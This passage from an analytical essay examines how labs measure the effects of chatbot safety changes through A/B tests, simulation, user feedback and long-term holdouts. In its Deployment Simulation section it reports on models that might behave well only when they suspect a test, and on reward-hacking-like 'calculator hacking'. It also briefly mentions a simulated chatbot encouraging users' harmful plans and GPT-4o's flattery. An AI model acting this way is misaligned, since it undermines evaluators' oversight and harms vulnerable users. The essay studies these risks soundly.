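The latest scores for teenagers are more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card published on October 7, includes tests on users under 18. According to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the failure rate rose from about 7% to 27%. GPT-6 Luna began reaching free users on October 8. OpenAI's index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists a further update to the Luna card dated October 29, so the model now in use may score differently.

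These tests are deliberately hard, so a score of 0.734 does not mean that a quarter of replies to teenagers encourage dependence. But a drop this large needs an explanation, and an ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to finding one. If one user in ten is under 18, the lab needs ten times as many accounts to measure replies to them as precisely as replies to all users.

### What "no increase observed" can support

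"We did not observe an increase" can mean that the measured rate stayed level or fell, or that it rose by too little to be statistically significant. In the second sense, a company can truthfully make this statement even if bad replies rose by half during the test.

Even if the two groups had exactly the same number of bad replies, the conclusion would depend on that number. For counts of $a$ and $b$ in groups of equal size, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is

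$$\frac{b}{a}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}\right)$$

The table applies this to equal counts, again assuming one bad reply in 40,000, independent replies and perfect grading.

| Bad replies found in each group | Replies graded per group | Plausible new rate, relative to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 0.3 to 3.5 times |
| 10 | 400,000 | 0.4 to 2.4 times |
| 50 | 2 million | 0.7 to 1.5 times |
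| 100 | 4 million | 0.8 to 1.3 times |
| 400 | 16 million | 0.9 to 1.15 times |

If OpenAI found 100 bad self-harm replies in each group, its statement about GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence against a large increase in live traffic. But if it found only five in each, the true rate could have tripled, as the failure rate did offline. OpenAI presumably knows which number is closer and could publish the counts without revealing anything about individual users.

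Small increases in the rate of a rare harm can add up over several releases, as small losses of return visits can. Three updates that each raise the rate by 50% leave it at 3.4 times its original level, and each could pass a test too small to detect the change. Pooling data from several releases would help OpenAI notice the increase.

A non-inferiority test would give a clearer result, but it takes a lot of data. If the lab allows the rate of bad replies to rise by no more than a quarter, a safety change would still fail the test with 100 bad replies in each group. A lab with fewer cases than that has to base its decision on other evidence.

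### How both results can be right

The offline and online results may not even conflict. Imagine that one in 100 live conversations about self-harm is as difficult as the offline test. In those conversations, the share of bad replies triples from 3.3% to 9.9%, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other 99, it stays at 0.5%. The overall share then goes from

$$0.01\times3.3\%+0.99\times0.5\%\approx0.53\%$$

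to about 0.59%, a rise of one eighth. To detect a change that small, the lab would need about 1,000 bad replies in each group, so even a large A/B test would probably show "no increase".

All of the added harm in this example falls on people in long, difficult conversations, who may well be at the greatest risk. A lab that let the live average override the offline test would miss the cases the test was built to find. But if almost no real conversations resemble the test, the lab could hold back a better model because of failures that hardly ever happen.

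To find out which is true, graders could find live conversations that resemble the test and count the failures in them. OpenAI could also check whether bad replies in live traffic fell after its June update, when failures with simulated users fell from 14.8% to 3.3%, the largest recent change in the table. If they did, the offline test probably predicts bad replies in live traffic.

### Deployment Simulation

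The experimental method that OpenAI used for the GPT-5.5 system card is another way to bring the two kinds of evidence together. OpenAI now calls it Deployment Simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how it works:

1. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, and automatically removes identifying information.
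2. It deletes the old model's reply but keeps everything that came before it.
3. The candidate model writes a new reply.
4. Automated graders look for known kinds of bad behavior, and a separate audit searches for new kinds.
5. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI takes the same measurement on real traffic and compares the two.

OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of undesirable behavior, such as lying about tools and producing disallowed sexual content. It registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking before seeing the outcome, so it could not adjust them afterward. Its forecasts for the earlier GPT-5 models are weaker evidence because it made them in retrospect.

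The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15. Some errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the direction and the new rate substantially better than OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts did, and better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, which was the only new kind of misbehavior that OpenAI found in this traffic.

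OpenAI separated two sources of forecast error. The first is the simulation itself. OpenAI measured it by simulating a model already in service with the same prompts as in real use, so any gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation. This was the larger source, especially for the worst errors. For instance, web pages and files change, so a repeated search may return something different. The second source is that people use a new model differently. OpenAI measured this by comparing forecasts from older prompts with forecasts from prompts sent after the release. Using the most recent conversations reduced this error.

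Models also seem unable to tell the simulation from real use, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be less likely to distort the result. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all examples from some traditional benchmarks.

OpenAI has also adapted the method to AI agents by having another model imitate the tools they use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

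### What simulation adds to an A/B test

An A/B test requires a lab to expose users to a risky model and wait for rare events. The lab can instead look for these events in a simulation, by running the model on months of past conversations without sending the new replies to anyone. Both versions of the model can also answer the same messages, so a difference between them can't come from one group having had more people in crisis.

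The lab could choose which conversations to replay. For the router, it could run the classifier on past traffic, take 7,500 flagged conversations from different users, and have both the default model and the cautious model write the next reply. If 5% of the default model's replies are bad, this sample would probably be enough to detect a 20% difference, without waiting for 750,000 accounts to pass through each group. The lab would still need to check unflagged conversations for people the classifier missed.

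Simulation is less useful for forecasting small changes in the live rate. Its forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is more than the 20% change in the earlier calculations. A forecast that bad replies will rise by 20% therefore means little by itself, but a forecast that they will triple deserves attention. Comparing two models in simulation should cancel some of the error, because both would face the same imperfect copies of search results and files, though OpenAI's median error does not measure how much.

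OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Bad replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania would be at that limit if 5% of replies to them fail. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To find harms that rare, a lab has to rely on difficult prompts and on testers who deliberately try to cause them.

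The most important limit for chatbots is that the simulation stops after one reply. OpenAI says that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. This may be true for behaviors that a grader can recognize in a single reply, but it is less likely to hold for emotional reliance, which can develop over weeks. The earlier replies in the conversation also came from the old model. With a slightly more flattering new model, the same person's conversation might have been quite different by the twentieth message, and testing only the twentieth reply would not show that.

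Tests with simulated users fill part of this gap because the simulated user can respond to each reply. In August 2026, the evaluation group Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis, averaging about 20 messages each. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied anonymized information about how real people use their chatbots for mental health support, which helped make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce found that newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes handled less clear cases poorly, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A router would have trouble with the same conversations because its classifier has to distinguish a novelist from someone describing their own plans as fiction.

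Only live use, not simulation, can show how people react to the cautious model, including whether they resent it, close the app or call a sister. If 1% of users were in the treatment group, releasing the router to everyone gives the lab 100 times as much live data per week and makes its estimate of the rate of bad replies about ten times more precise. But the lab also loses its control group unless it keeps some users on the old version.

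## How do novelty and selection distort early results?

A control group protects a test against many errors, but results from the first week or two can still be misleading. People react to novelty as well as to the change itself, and their first reaction may not last. The people who rate answers, complain online or keep using the product also differ from everyone else.

### Novelty and primacy effects

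A novelty effect is a change in behavior that occurs because a feature is new, and it fades with time. *A dirty dozen* gives an example from Microsoft's Edge browser. In a four-week test, some users saw a one-time tip suggesting that they add a favorite site to the new tab page. Clicks on favorite sites rose by 2.07%, but the gain came from the visit in which people saw the tip. Microsoft found no significant difference on later visits.

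A primacy effect, the opposite of a novelty effect, makes early results look worse than later ones because users accustomed to the old version resist the new one at first or need time to learn it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) uses the term for benefits that appear only after people become familiar with a feature.

Early engagement can also be a sign of confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN homepage that replaced a link to Outlook.com with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose 28% on that button and 27% on the one next to it. Microsoft concluded that people were clicking again because they had not got what they expected, and stopped the test early. Chatbot users who reword a message several times to get past a new filter would raise message counts in the same way.

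In the router example, a one-week test could go wrong in several ways:

| Early reaction | Metric | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Users resent the cautious model's voice, then get used to it | Return visits | Overstates the lasting loss |
| Users test the router out of curiosity, then stop | Messages per user | Hides a loss of use |
| Users gradually learn which words set off the classifier | Bad replies | Overstates the lasting safety benefit |

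The last error is the most dangerous. If people in distress learn to present their own plans as fiction, the default model will answer them again, and the early drop in bad replies will partly reverse. A lab could miss this if it extended the test only to check whether return visits recovered.

### Plotting the effect over time

The usual check is to plot the difference between the groups against days since first exposure, which for the router means days since a user's first flagged message. Calendar dates work less well because users enter the test on different days, so each date mixes first reactions with later ones.

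Even this plot can mislead. As Sadeghi and colleagues point out, the users with the most days of exposure are probably the most loyal, so the line can slope even if nobody's reaction has changed. They avoid this by following the same users and subtracting the change in the control group:

$$\hat\delta_t=(T_t-T_1)-(C_t-C_1)$$

Here $T_t$ and $C_t$ are the averages for treatment and control in period $t$. Suppose that 54% of flagged users with the router return in week one and 57% in week three, while the control group goes from 60% to 59%. Then $\hat\delta$ is 3 − (−1) = 4 percentage points, and the loss has shrunk from 6 points to 2. The lab should compare its margin with the later figure, and run the test for longer if the loss is still shrinking. (Some effects take months to appear, which requires a long-term holdout.)

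This method can confuse adaptation with seasonal changes. If the router matters more during exams, its effect will fade when exams end. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes a cleaner design from LinkedIn. The company gives the new version to one random group, waits for the effect to settle, then gives it to a second random group. On any day after that, the groups differ only in how long they have had the new version. A lab that releases the router to random groups in stages can make this comparison with almost no extra work.

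Comparing new with existing users also helps, because new users have no habits from the old version. If only existing users return less often, they are probably resisting the change. If new users leave at the same rate, the cautious model itself is more likely the cause. The comparison is imperfect because many new users are only trying the product and would leave anyway.

Chen and colleagues also found a pattern that can be mistaken for novelty, which they call the trigger-day effect. Suppose the router cuts messages by 20% on days when it fires and has no effect on other days. Flagged users write equally often every day and set off the classifier on one day in ten. If analysts count each user from the first flagged day onward, the measured drop is 20% on the first day of the test, about 6% after one week and 4% after two. The drop shrinks because the later totals include more days on which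 the router did nothing, not because users adapted. The lab can check for this by comparing flagged days early in the test with flagged days late in the test.

### Who rates a chatbot's answers

Published figures support Microsoft's warning that few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted heart reactions to Meta AI's messages. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) report feedback rates for two of Meta's research chatbots.

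| Chatbot | Feedback | Share of replies | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% | 2% |
| Meta AI | Heart reaction | About 0.1% | – |
| BlenderBot 3, larger version | Thumbs up / down | 4.0% / 3.0% | – |
| BlenderBot 3x | Thumbs up / down | 2.6% / 2.2% | 19% |

The rating rate depends greatly on whether replies or users are counted. On BlenderBot 3x, under 5% of replies got a rating, but 31% of users rated at least one. Rates are also higher when the product asks for a score at the end of a conversation. In Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for voice chatbots, users rated just under half of the conversations with one competing chatbot, according to *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020).

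Interface design is part of the reason users don't give feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 AI products in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that feedback forms were often hard to find and unclearly worded. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Of the 78 who had not given feedback through the interface, about a third said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason.

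In the same survey, daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product's performance, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive. The sample leaned toward young men and early adopters, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a company that waits for users to report harm through the feedback button will probably hear mostly about bugs.

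People also choose which replies to rate. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. When they trained a model strongly toward hearts, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Their model for predicting hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them. A safety restriction that works as intended can therefore reduce positive ratings.

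The overall direction of the bias varies. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system where unhappy users rated more often, so ratings suggested that 34% of answers were satisfactory when the corrected estimate was 83%. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found the opposite in a customer chat service, where ratings were too positive partly because many customers didn't leave one.

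Randomization removes this bias only if the change doesn't affect who rates. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with and without the router. In the control group, 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Out of 10,000 users, that gives 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 57%. If the router makes dissatisfied users angrier, so that 6% of them rate, there are 120 thumbs-down and approval falls to 40%, even though satisfaction hasn't changed.

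One remedy is to weight ratings by topic. If coding makes up half of all conversations but only a tenth of ratings, analysts can make coding count for half of the average. This works only if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, the plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and corrections without outside information were still off by 22 to 33. Adding rough assumptions about how often people rate reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Analysts can't get those assumptions from ratings alone, since many thumbs-down could come from many unhappy users or from a few who rate often. Grading a random sample of conversations is more direct, and the lab already needs such a sample to measure bad replies.

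A trend in data from conversations with user feedback may reflect a change in who gives feedback. In such conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. They could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in who gave feedback, in users' trust, or in the models.

### Volunteers and complainers

People who join an opt-in test, like the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised in 2025, probably use the chatbot more and tolerate change better than other users. A lab can randomize among them and get a valid estimate for volunteers, but it may not apply to anyone else. Volunteers are more useful for finding problems than for estimating effects on all users. If several say that the cautious model sounds cold, the lab can ask its graders to check for that.

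Public complaints are even more selective. About 80% of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents did not report sharing feedback about ChatGPT anywhere else. The subscribers who complained about OpenAI's router in September 2025 showed that it annoyed some people, but not how many. Users whom the cautious model had calmed down had little reason to post about it. Still, a company should not dismiss complaints because they come from a minority. The users who complained about GPT-4o's flattery were right, whatever share of users they represented. A lab can use complaints to decide what to measure, then measure it in a random sample.

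### Counting only the users who stay

A metric that covers only active users can improve because less engaged users have left. Meta's depth metric in *CharacterFlywheel* has this weakness. For example, if a chatbot has 60 light users who spend 5 minutes a week with it and 40 heavy users who spend 50, and a change drives away half of the light users, the average per active user rises from 23 minutes to about 31, even if the remaining users spend no more time than before.

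| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 100 | 70 |
| Total minutes | 2,300 | 2,150 |
| Minutes per active user | 23 | 30.7 |
| Minutes per original user | 23 | 21.5 |

Time per active user rises by a third although nobody uses the product more. Meta also reports breadth, which would fall in this case, so anyone who reads both numbers should notice the problem. The error can also go the other way, since a restriction that reassured light users enough to keep them would lower average time per active user.

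The remedy is to keep everyone originally in the group in the denominator and count absent users as zero. Sadeghi and colleagues do this for metrics such as clicks and time spent, where a missing value can reasonably be treated as zero.

Counting users who leave as having had no bad replies can make the router look safer than it is. Suppose that 1,000 flagged users include 100 at especially high risk, and that 20 of these and 30 of the other 900 get a bad reply. If the router improved no replies but drove away all 100 high-risk users, the number of people getting bad replies would fall from 50 to 30, and the lab would record a 40% improvement. The lab should therefore report departures next to the rate of bad replies, and look at which users left.

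### Comparing conversations in which a restriction fired

Conversations in which the router fired would differ from the rest even if the router had no effect, because the classifier selects people who seem to be in distress. Comparing the two groups is therefore an unreliable way to judge the router. Comparing the same conversation before and after the router fires is also unreliable, because the classifier tends to flag a message when distress is at its worst, and some people would have calmed down anyway.

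The router test avoids both problems because its classifier also runs silently in the control group, which shows who would have set off the router there. But the logging has to be identical in both groups. Chen and colleagues report that about 10% of LinkedIn's experiments of this type used to give biased results. One tested a promotion at the top of the feed that disappeared after a member had clicked it or seen it more than twice. The software checked this limit before logging the member, so it stopped logging treated members who had reached the limit but kept logging everyone in the control group. The missing members tended to be the most active, which usually made the promotion look worse than it was. LinkedIn fixed this by logging first and checking the limit afterward. The router would have the same fault if its classifier stopped running once the cautious model had taken over.

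Splitting users by anything the treatment can change may also produce a false benefit. *A dirty dozen* reports that when Microsoft tested a new ranking algorithm for Bing, visits per user rose both among people who had seen a certain type of extra link and among people who had not, but did not change significantly across all users. The algorithm had shown the links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw them were less active than the rest of their old group but more active than the group they joined, so moving them raised both averages.

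Comparing group sizes often exposes these errors. If users are split evenly, 10,000 flagged users in control and 9,500 in treatment would be a warning, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 2,000 tests.

### Harm to a small group

An average can hide harm even when the lab counts everyone correctly. If the router raises return visits by one point among 90% of flagged users and lowers them by nine points among the other 10%, the average effect is zero. A simulated chatbot learned to encourage rare users in harmful plans, which was an extreme case of the same problem.

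The lab can look for such groups if it names them before the test and defines them using data from before the test, such as age, past flags or hours of use in the previous month. If it defined heavy users by their hours during the test, a router that reduced use would move people out of the group. LinkedIn had this problem when it tested job recommendations on members who were not actively looking for work. The better recommendations turned some of them into active job seekers, which removed them from the test.

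Planning also limits false alarms, which become more likely with each added subgroup, just as they do with each added success metric. Analysts can correct for this in the same way, or treat a surprising result as a reason to run another test. Microsoft repeats tests even when the promising result is for all users rather than a subgroup. One Bing experiment improved an important metric with a p-value of 0.029, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 3% of the time. The improvement was not significant when Microsoft repeated the test with twice the traffic.

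Subgroup analysis needs a lot of data. To find out whether the router affects two equally large groups differently, the lab subtracts one group's estimated effect from the other's. The result has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many users as detecting the overall effect itself. When a test finds no significant difference between teenagers and adults, the reason is often only that the test was too small.

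Even a very large test can miss some harms. The lab can't analyze loneliness if it has no record of who is lonely. It also observes each person using only one version of the product. If the router persuades one in ten flagged users to stay and causes another one in ten to leave, the return rate is the same as if it had affected nobody.

### Memory, shared accounts and other chatbots

A/B tests assume that one user's version doesn't affect another user's results. Shared accounts can violate this assumption. If a parent and a teenager use the same login, the lab counts them as one user and may attribute the teenager's distress to the parent. Someone with two accounts may have the router on only one, which makes the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. Users also share tips with each other. Few have a reason to look for ways around the router during a small test, but after a full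 release such tips could spread quickly and make the router less effective.

When a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, those conversations can affect the test. For example, a flattering older model may have confirmed a user's belief that their family is spying on them, and that belief may now be stored as a fact about the user in the memory the cautious model uses. Randomization spreads such histories evenly over both groups, so they don't bias the comparison, but the measured effect may differ from the router's effect on new users. Reusing the groups from an earlier test is worse, because only one group will have experienced the earlier change. Chen and colleagues found this kind of carryover after LinkedIn tested a better algorithm for suggesting contacts, which had made members visit more often. They recommend assigning users to groups again for the new test.

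A user may also move to another chatbot. The company then sees fewer bad replies, although the person may still be getting them elsewhere. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flagged users get a bad reply from the default model. With the router, 100 people leave and 18 of the remaining 900 get a bad reply, so the company sees a 64% reduction. If half of those who left move to a companion app where one in five gets a bad reply, that adds ten people, and the true reduction is 44%. If the other app were much worse or many more people moved, the router could do more harm than good.

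These numbers are invented, and a company can't find the real ones in its own logs. Meta's breadth metric, for example, counts a user who has moved to a rival app the same as one who is spending more time with friends. The lab could ask people who left either the router group or the control group what they use now, though those in the worst trouble may not answer. An audience measurement firm, like the one OpenAI hired in 2023, may be able to see which apps people open but not what the chatbots tell them.

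Restrictions on companion apps would be a good place to look for displacement, since people who lose a character they are attached to have a strong reason to find a replacement. If an app barred minors, researchers could follow a panel of teenagers recruited before the ban and compare them with users of an app that had not changed its rules. The researchers would need to ask about well-being as well as app use, because both companies' usage data would look the same whether a teenager moved to a safer chatbot or a more dangerous one.

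## What can long-term holdouts show, and when is it right to withhold a protection?

A two-week test is too short to show whether people who talk to a chatbot every evening are lonelier a year later. To find out, a company can keep a long-term holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else has the new one. But when the new version adds a safety restriction, the people in the holdout go without that protection.

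Companies seldom wait that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that experiments typically last between three days and three months, though at least seven platforms had tested some individual features for longer.

### How holdouts work

The simplest design withholds one change from some users. The lab releases the router to everyone except a random 1% of accounts and compares the two groups six months later. If everything else has stayed the same for both, the difference is the router's long-run effect.

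A company can also withhold every change it makes over a period from one group of users. Platforms use such groups to set team goals over 6 to 12 months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Such a holdout would show the total of small losses from updates that each passed their own test, but not which update caused them.

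A third design adds a later period in which both groups get the same version. Google used it to study whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads altogether. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not work, because the change in users' habits was small compared with the immediate effect of showing different ads, and that effect drifted with the seasons and with other updates. So after about three months, Google showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier.

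The drawback is that no result arrives until the treatment ends. Google therefore added a comparison group that it drew afresh each day from people who otherwise saw the normal ads. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same changed ads, but only the long-term group was used to them. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, write the long-term effect as

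$$LTE=\tau+\lim_{t\to\infty}\delta_t$$

where $\tau$ is the effect on the first day of exposure and $\delta_t$ is the further change after $t$ days of getting used to the new version. Suppose that 80% of flagged users keep writing after the default model's reply, 70% after their first reply from the cautious model, and 76% once they have had the router for three months. Then $\tau$ is −10 points, $\delta_t$ is +6, and the effect after three months is −4.

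Staged releases like LinkedIn's can provide the same information. Simionato and colleagues combine the groups from every stage, giving more weight to the more precise comparisons. In their simulations, the confidence intervals were half as wide as with Google's daily groups.

### Google, Twitter and Facebook

Google's studies showed that people who had seen poor ads clicked less over time, so a short test might wrongly suggest that more ads bring in more money. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked drove the change. These studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and it reported that both users and the business benefited.

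When Twitter introduced a timeline ranked by an algorithm in 2016, it held out a random 1% of users, who kept the old timeline of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking increased the reach of the largest mainstream right-wing party more than that of its left-wing counterpart. In Canada, it raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%.

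So a holdout can answer questions that come up years after it began. But Twitter kept changing the ranking algorithm, partly in response to what this experiment showed, so the results don't describe the effect of any one version. People in the holdout also saw posts that users with ranked timelines had shared, which probably made the two groups more alike.

Cunningham and colleagues cite another study of the same holdout, which found that people in the holdout saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, but the share of those posts that were "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher. This implies that they saw roughly a third fewer such posts in total, so which timeline is safer depends on whether one measures the share of posts that are abusive or the number each person sees.

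Facebook has kept a random group of users almost free of ads since 2013. In 2022, the group was 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. That year, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users, both with and without ads, for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a random 2% of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly.

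People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the median payment they would accept to give it up was almost the same, $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −$3.06 to $1.25. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that ads made the product noticeably worse. For the router, too, a drop in time spent may overstate how much value users lose.

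The researchers, five of whom worked for Meta at the time, invited only people who still used Facebook, so the study missed anyone whom ads had driven away. Price is also a poor measure of well-being, since a person who feels unable to stop using an app may demand a lot of money to give it up.

### When early and late results differ

Neither the Twitter study nor the Facebook one compares early effects with late ones. Sigerson and colleagues and Brynjolfsson and colleagues collect cases in which companies or researchers did:

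| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its feed ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Above the holdout after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
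| Pandora, a music service, varied its number of audio ads | More ads reduced listening | Over 21 months, about three times the effect a one-month test would have shown |

The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted had found reversals like the first three to be rare. At Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests. The experts also thought that published cases exaggerate the problem, because a reversal makes a better story. Some of the cases are also poorly documented. The later Facebook ranking result comes from a journalist's book, and the YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in another.

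Still, the reversals are concentrated in changes to content quality. These resemble safety restrictions more than most product changes do, because both can remove something that holds attention in the short run. A lab therefore shouldn't rely much on the 95% agreement at Netflix, especially since two months is not long for a habit or dependence to develop.

Even without a reversal, a short test can badly understate a change in return visits. Sigerson and colleagues report that changes to ranking on social media take about a month to reach half their long-term effect on daily use. If the remaining gap keeps halving every 30 days, the share of the effect visible after $t$ days is $1-2^{-t/30}$, or about 28% after two weeks. If the router followed the same pattern, a loss of 0.5 points on day 14 would grow to about 1.8 points. Nobody has published such a curve for chatbots, so a lab would need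 at least one long holdout to learn whether its two-week margins are roughly right.

### Predicting long-run effects from short tests

Companies would prefer not to wait, so they use surrogates, short-run measures that stand in for long-run ones. The best-known method is the surrogate index, developed by Athey and colleagues. Analysts first use past data to learn how early behavior $S$, such as active days in the first two weeks, and user characteristics $X$ predict a later outcome $Y$, such as still using the product after six months. They then apply this prediction to both groups in a new experiment:

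$$\text{predicted effect}=E[\mu(S,X)\mid \text{treatment}]-E[\mu(S,X)\mid \text{control}]$$

Here $\mu(S,X)$ is the average later outcome of past users with the same early behavior and characteristics.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions the method relies on. First, the short experiment must be properly randomized. Second, the relation between early and late behavior must be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Third, the change must affect the later outcome only through the early measures, an assumption called surrogacy, so that once analysts know $S$ and $X$, also knowing which version a user had does not help them predict $Y$.

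A farewell teaser would violate this assumption. Suppose that in past data, each extra active day in the first two weeks goes with a five percentage point higher chance of staying for six months, mostly because people who find the chatbot useful come back. If teasers add 0.4 active days, the index predicts a gain of two percentage points. But users who came back for the teasers don't find the chatbot any more useful, and may leave when they tire of being teased. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this kind of failure, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

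The past data may also be misleading from the start. People with a lot of free time use a product more in their first two weeks and also stay longer, so the index can attribute their staying to early use when free time caused both. Sigerson and colleagues note that the usual confidence intervals for a surrogate index leave out this source of error and are often much narrower than those for the real long-run outcome.

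The early value of the long-run metric is the simplest surrogate and is often hard to beat. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the Netflix study, concludes that under reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more, shorter tests outweighs the loss of reliability. That may be right for a streaming service deciding which features keep subscribers.

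Even a perfect prediction of retention could lead to the wrong safety decision. A chatbot that makes people dependent may keep them for years, and a good surrogate index would correctly predict that high retention, which would count as a success. The lab would instead have to predict outcomes such as loneliness or reliance on the chatbot, and it can't learn how early behavior predicts loneliness without measuring loneliness in some long experiments.

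### Month-long trials of chatbot use

A few researchers have run such experiments, though none lasted longer than about a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the OpenAI and MIT trial that colleagues at OpenAI had found too small. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

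*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the researchers registered two questions in advance, one about voice and one about topic. With time spent held constant, people in the engaging-voice group ended 0.11 points less emotionally dependent than the text group on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points less lonely on a four-point scale. Personal topics left people 0.03 points lonelier than freely chosen ones, but 0.06 points less dependent. These effects are small, and some go against the common expectation that a more humanlike chatbot makes people more attached.

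They are also not purely randomized comparisons, because people chose how long to talk. Those with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If the voice increased dependence by making people talk longer, holding time constant would remove that part of the harm from the estimate. The unadjusted difference between the groups would be more useful for deciding whether to offer the voice.

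The trial's best-known result, that heavy users fared worse, is a correlation, and worsening loneliness may have caused the heavy use. People whose daily use was one standard deviation higher ended 0.10 points more dependent and 0.03 points lonelier, and socialized less. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant had one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did socializing, and the season could explain both.

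To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly vary how much people use a chatbot. A chatbot company could do that by giving a session limit or a break reminder to a random group of users. If the users with the limit were less lonely three months later than those without it, their original loneliness couldn't explain the difference, because it would have been the same on average in both groups.

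*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a change that a company might make. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, adjusted the inner workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself, while the least was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

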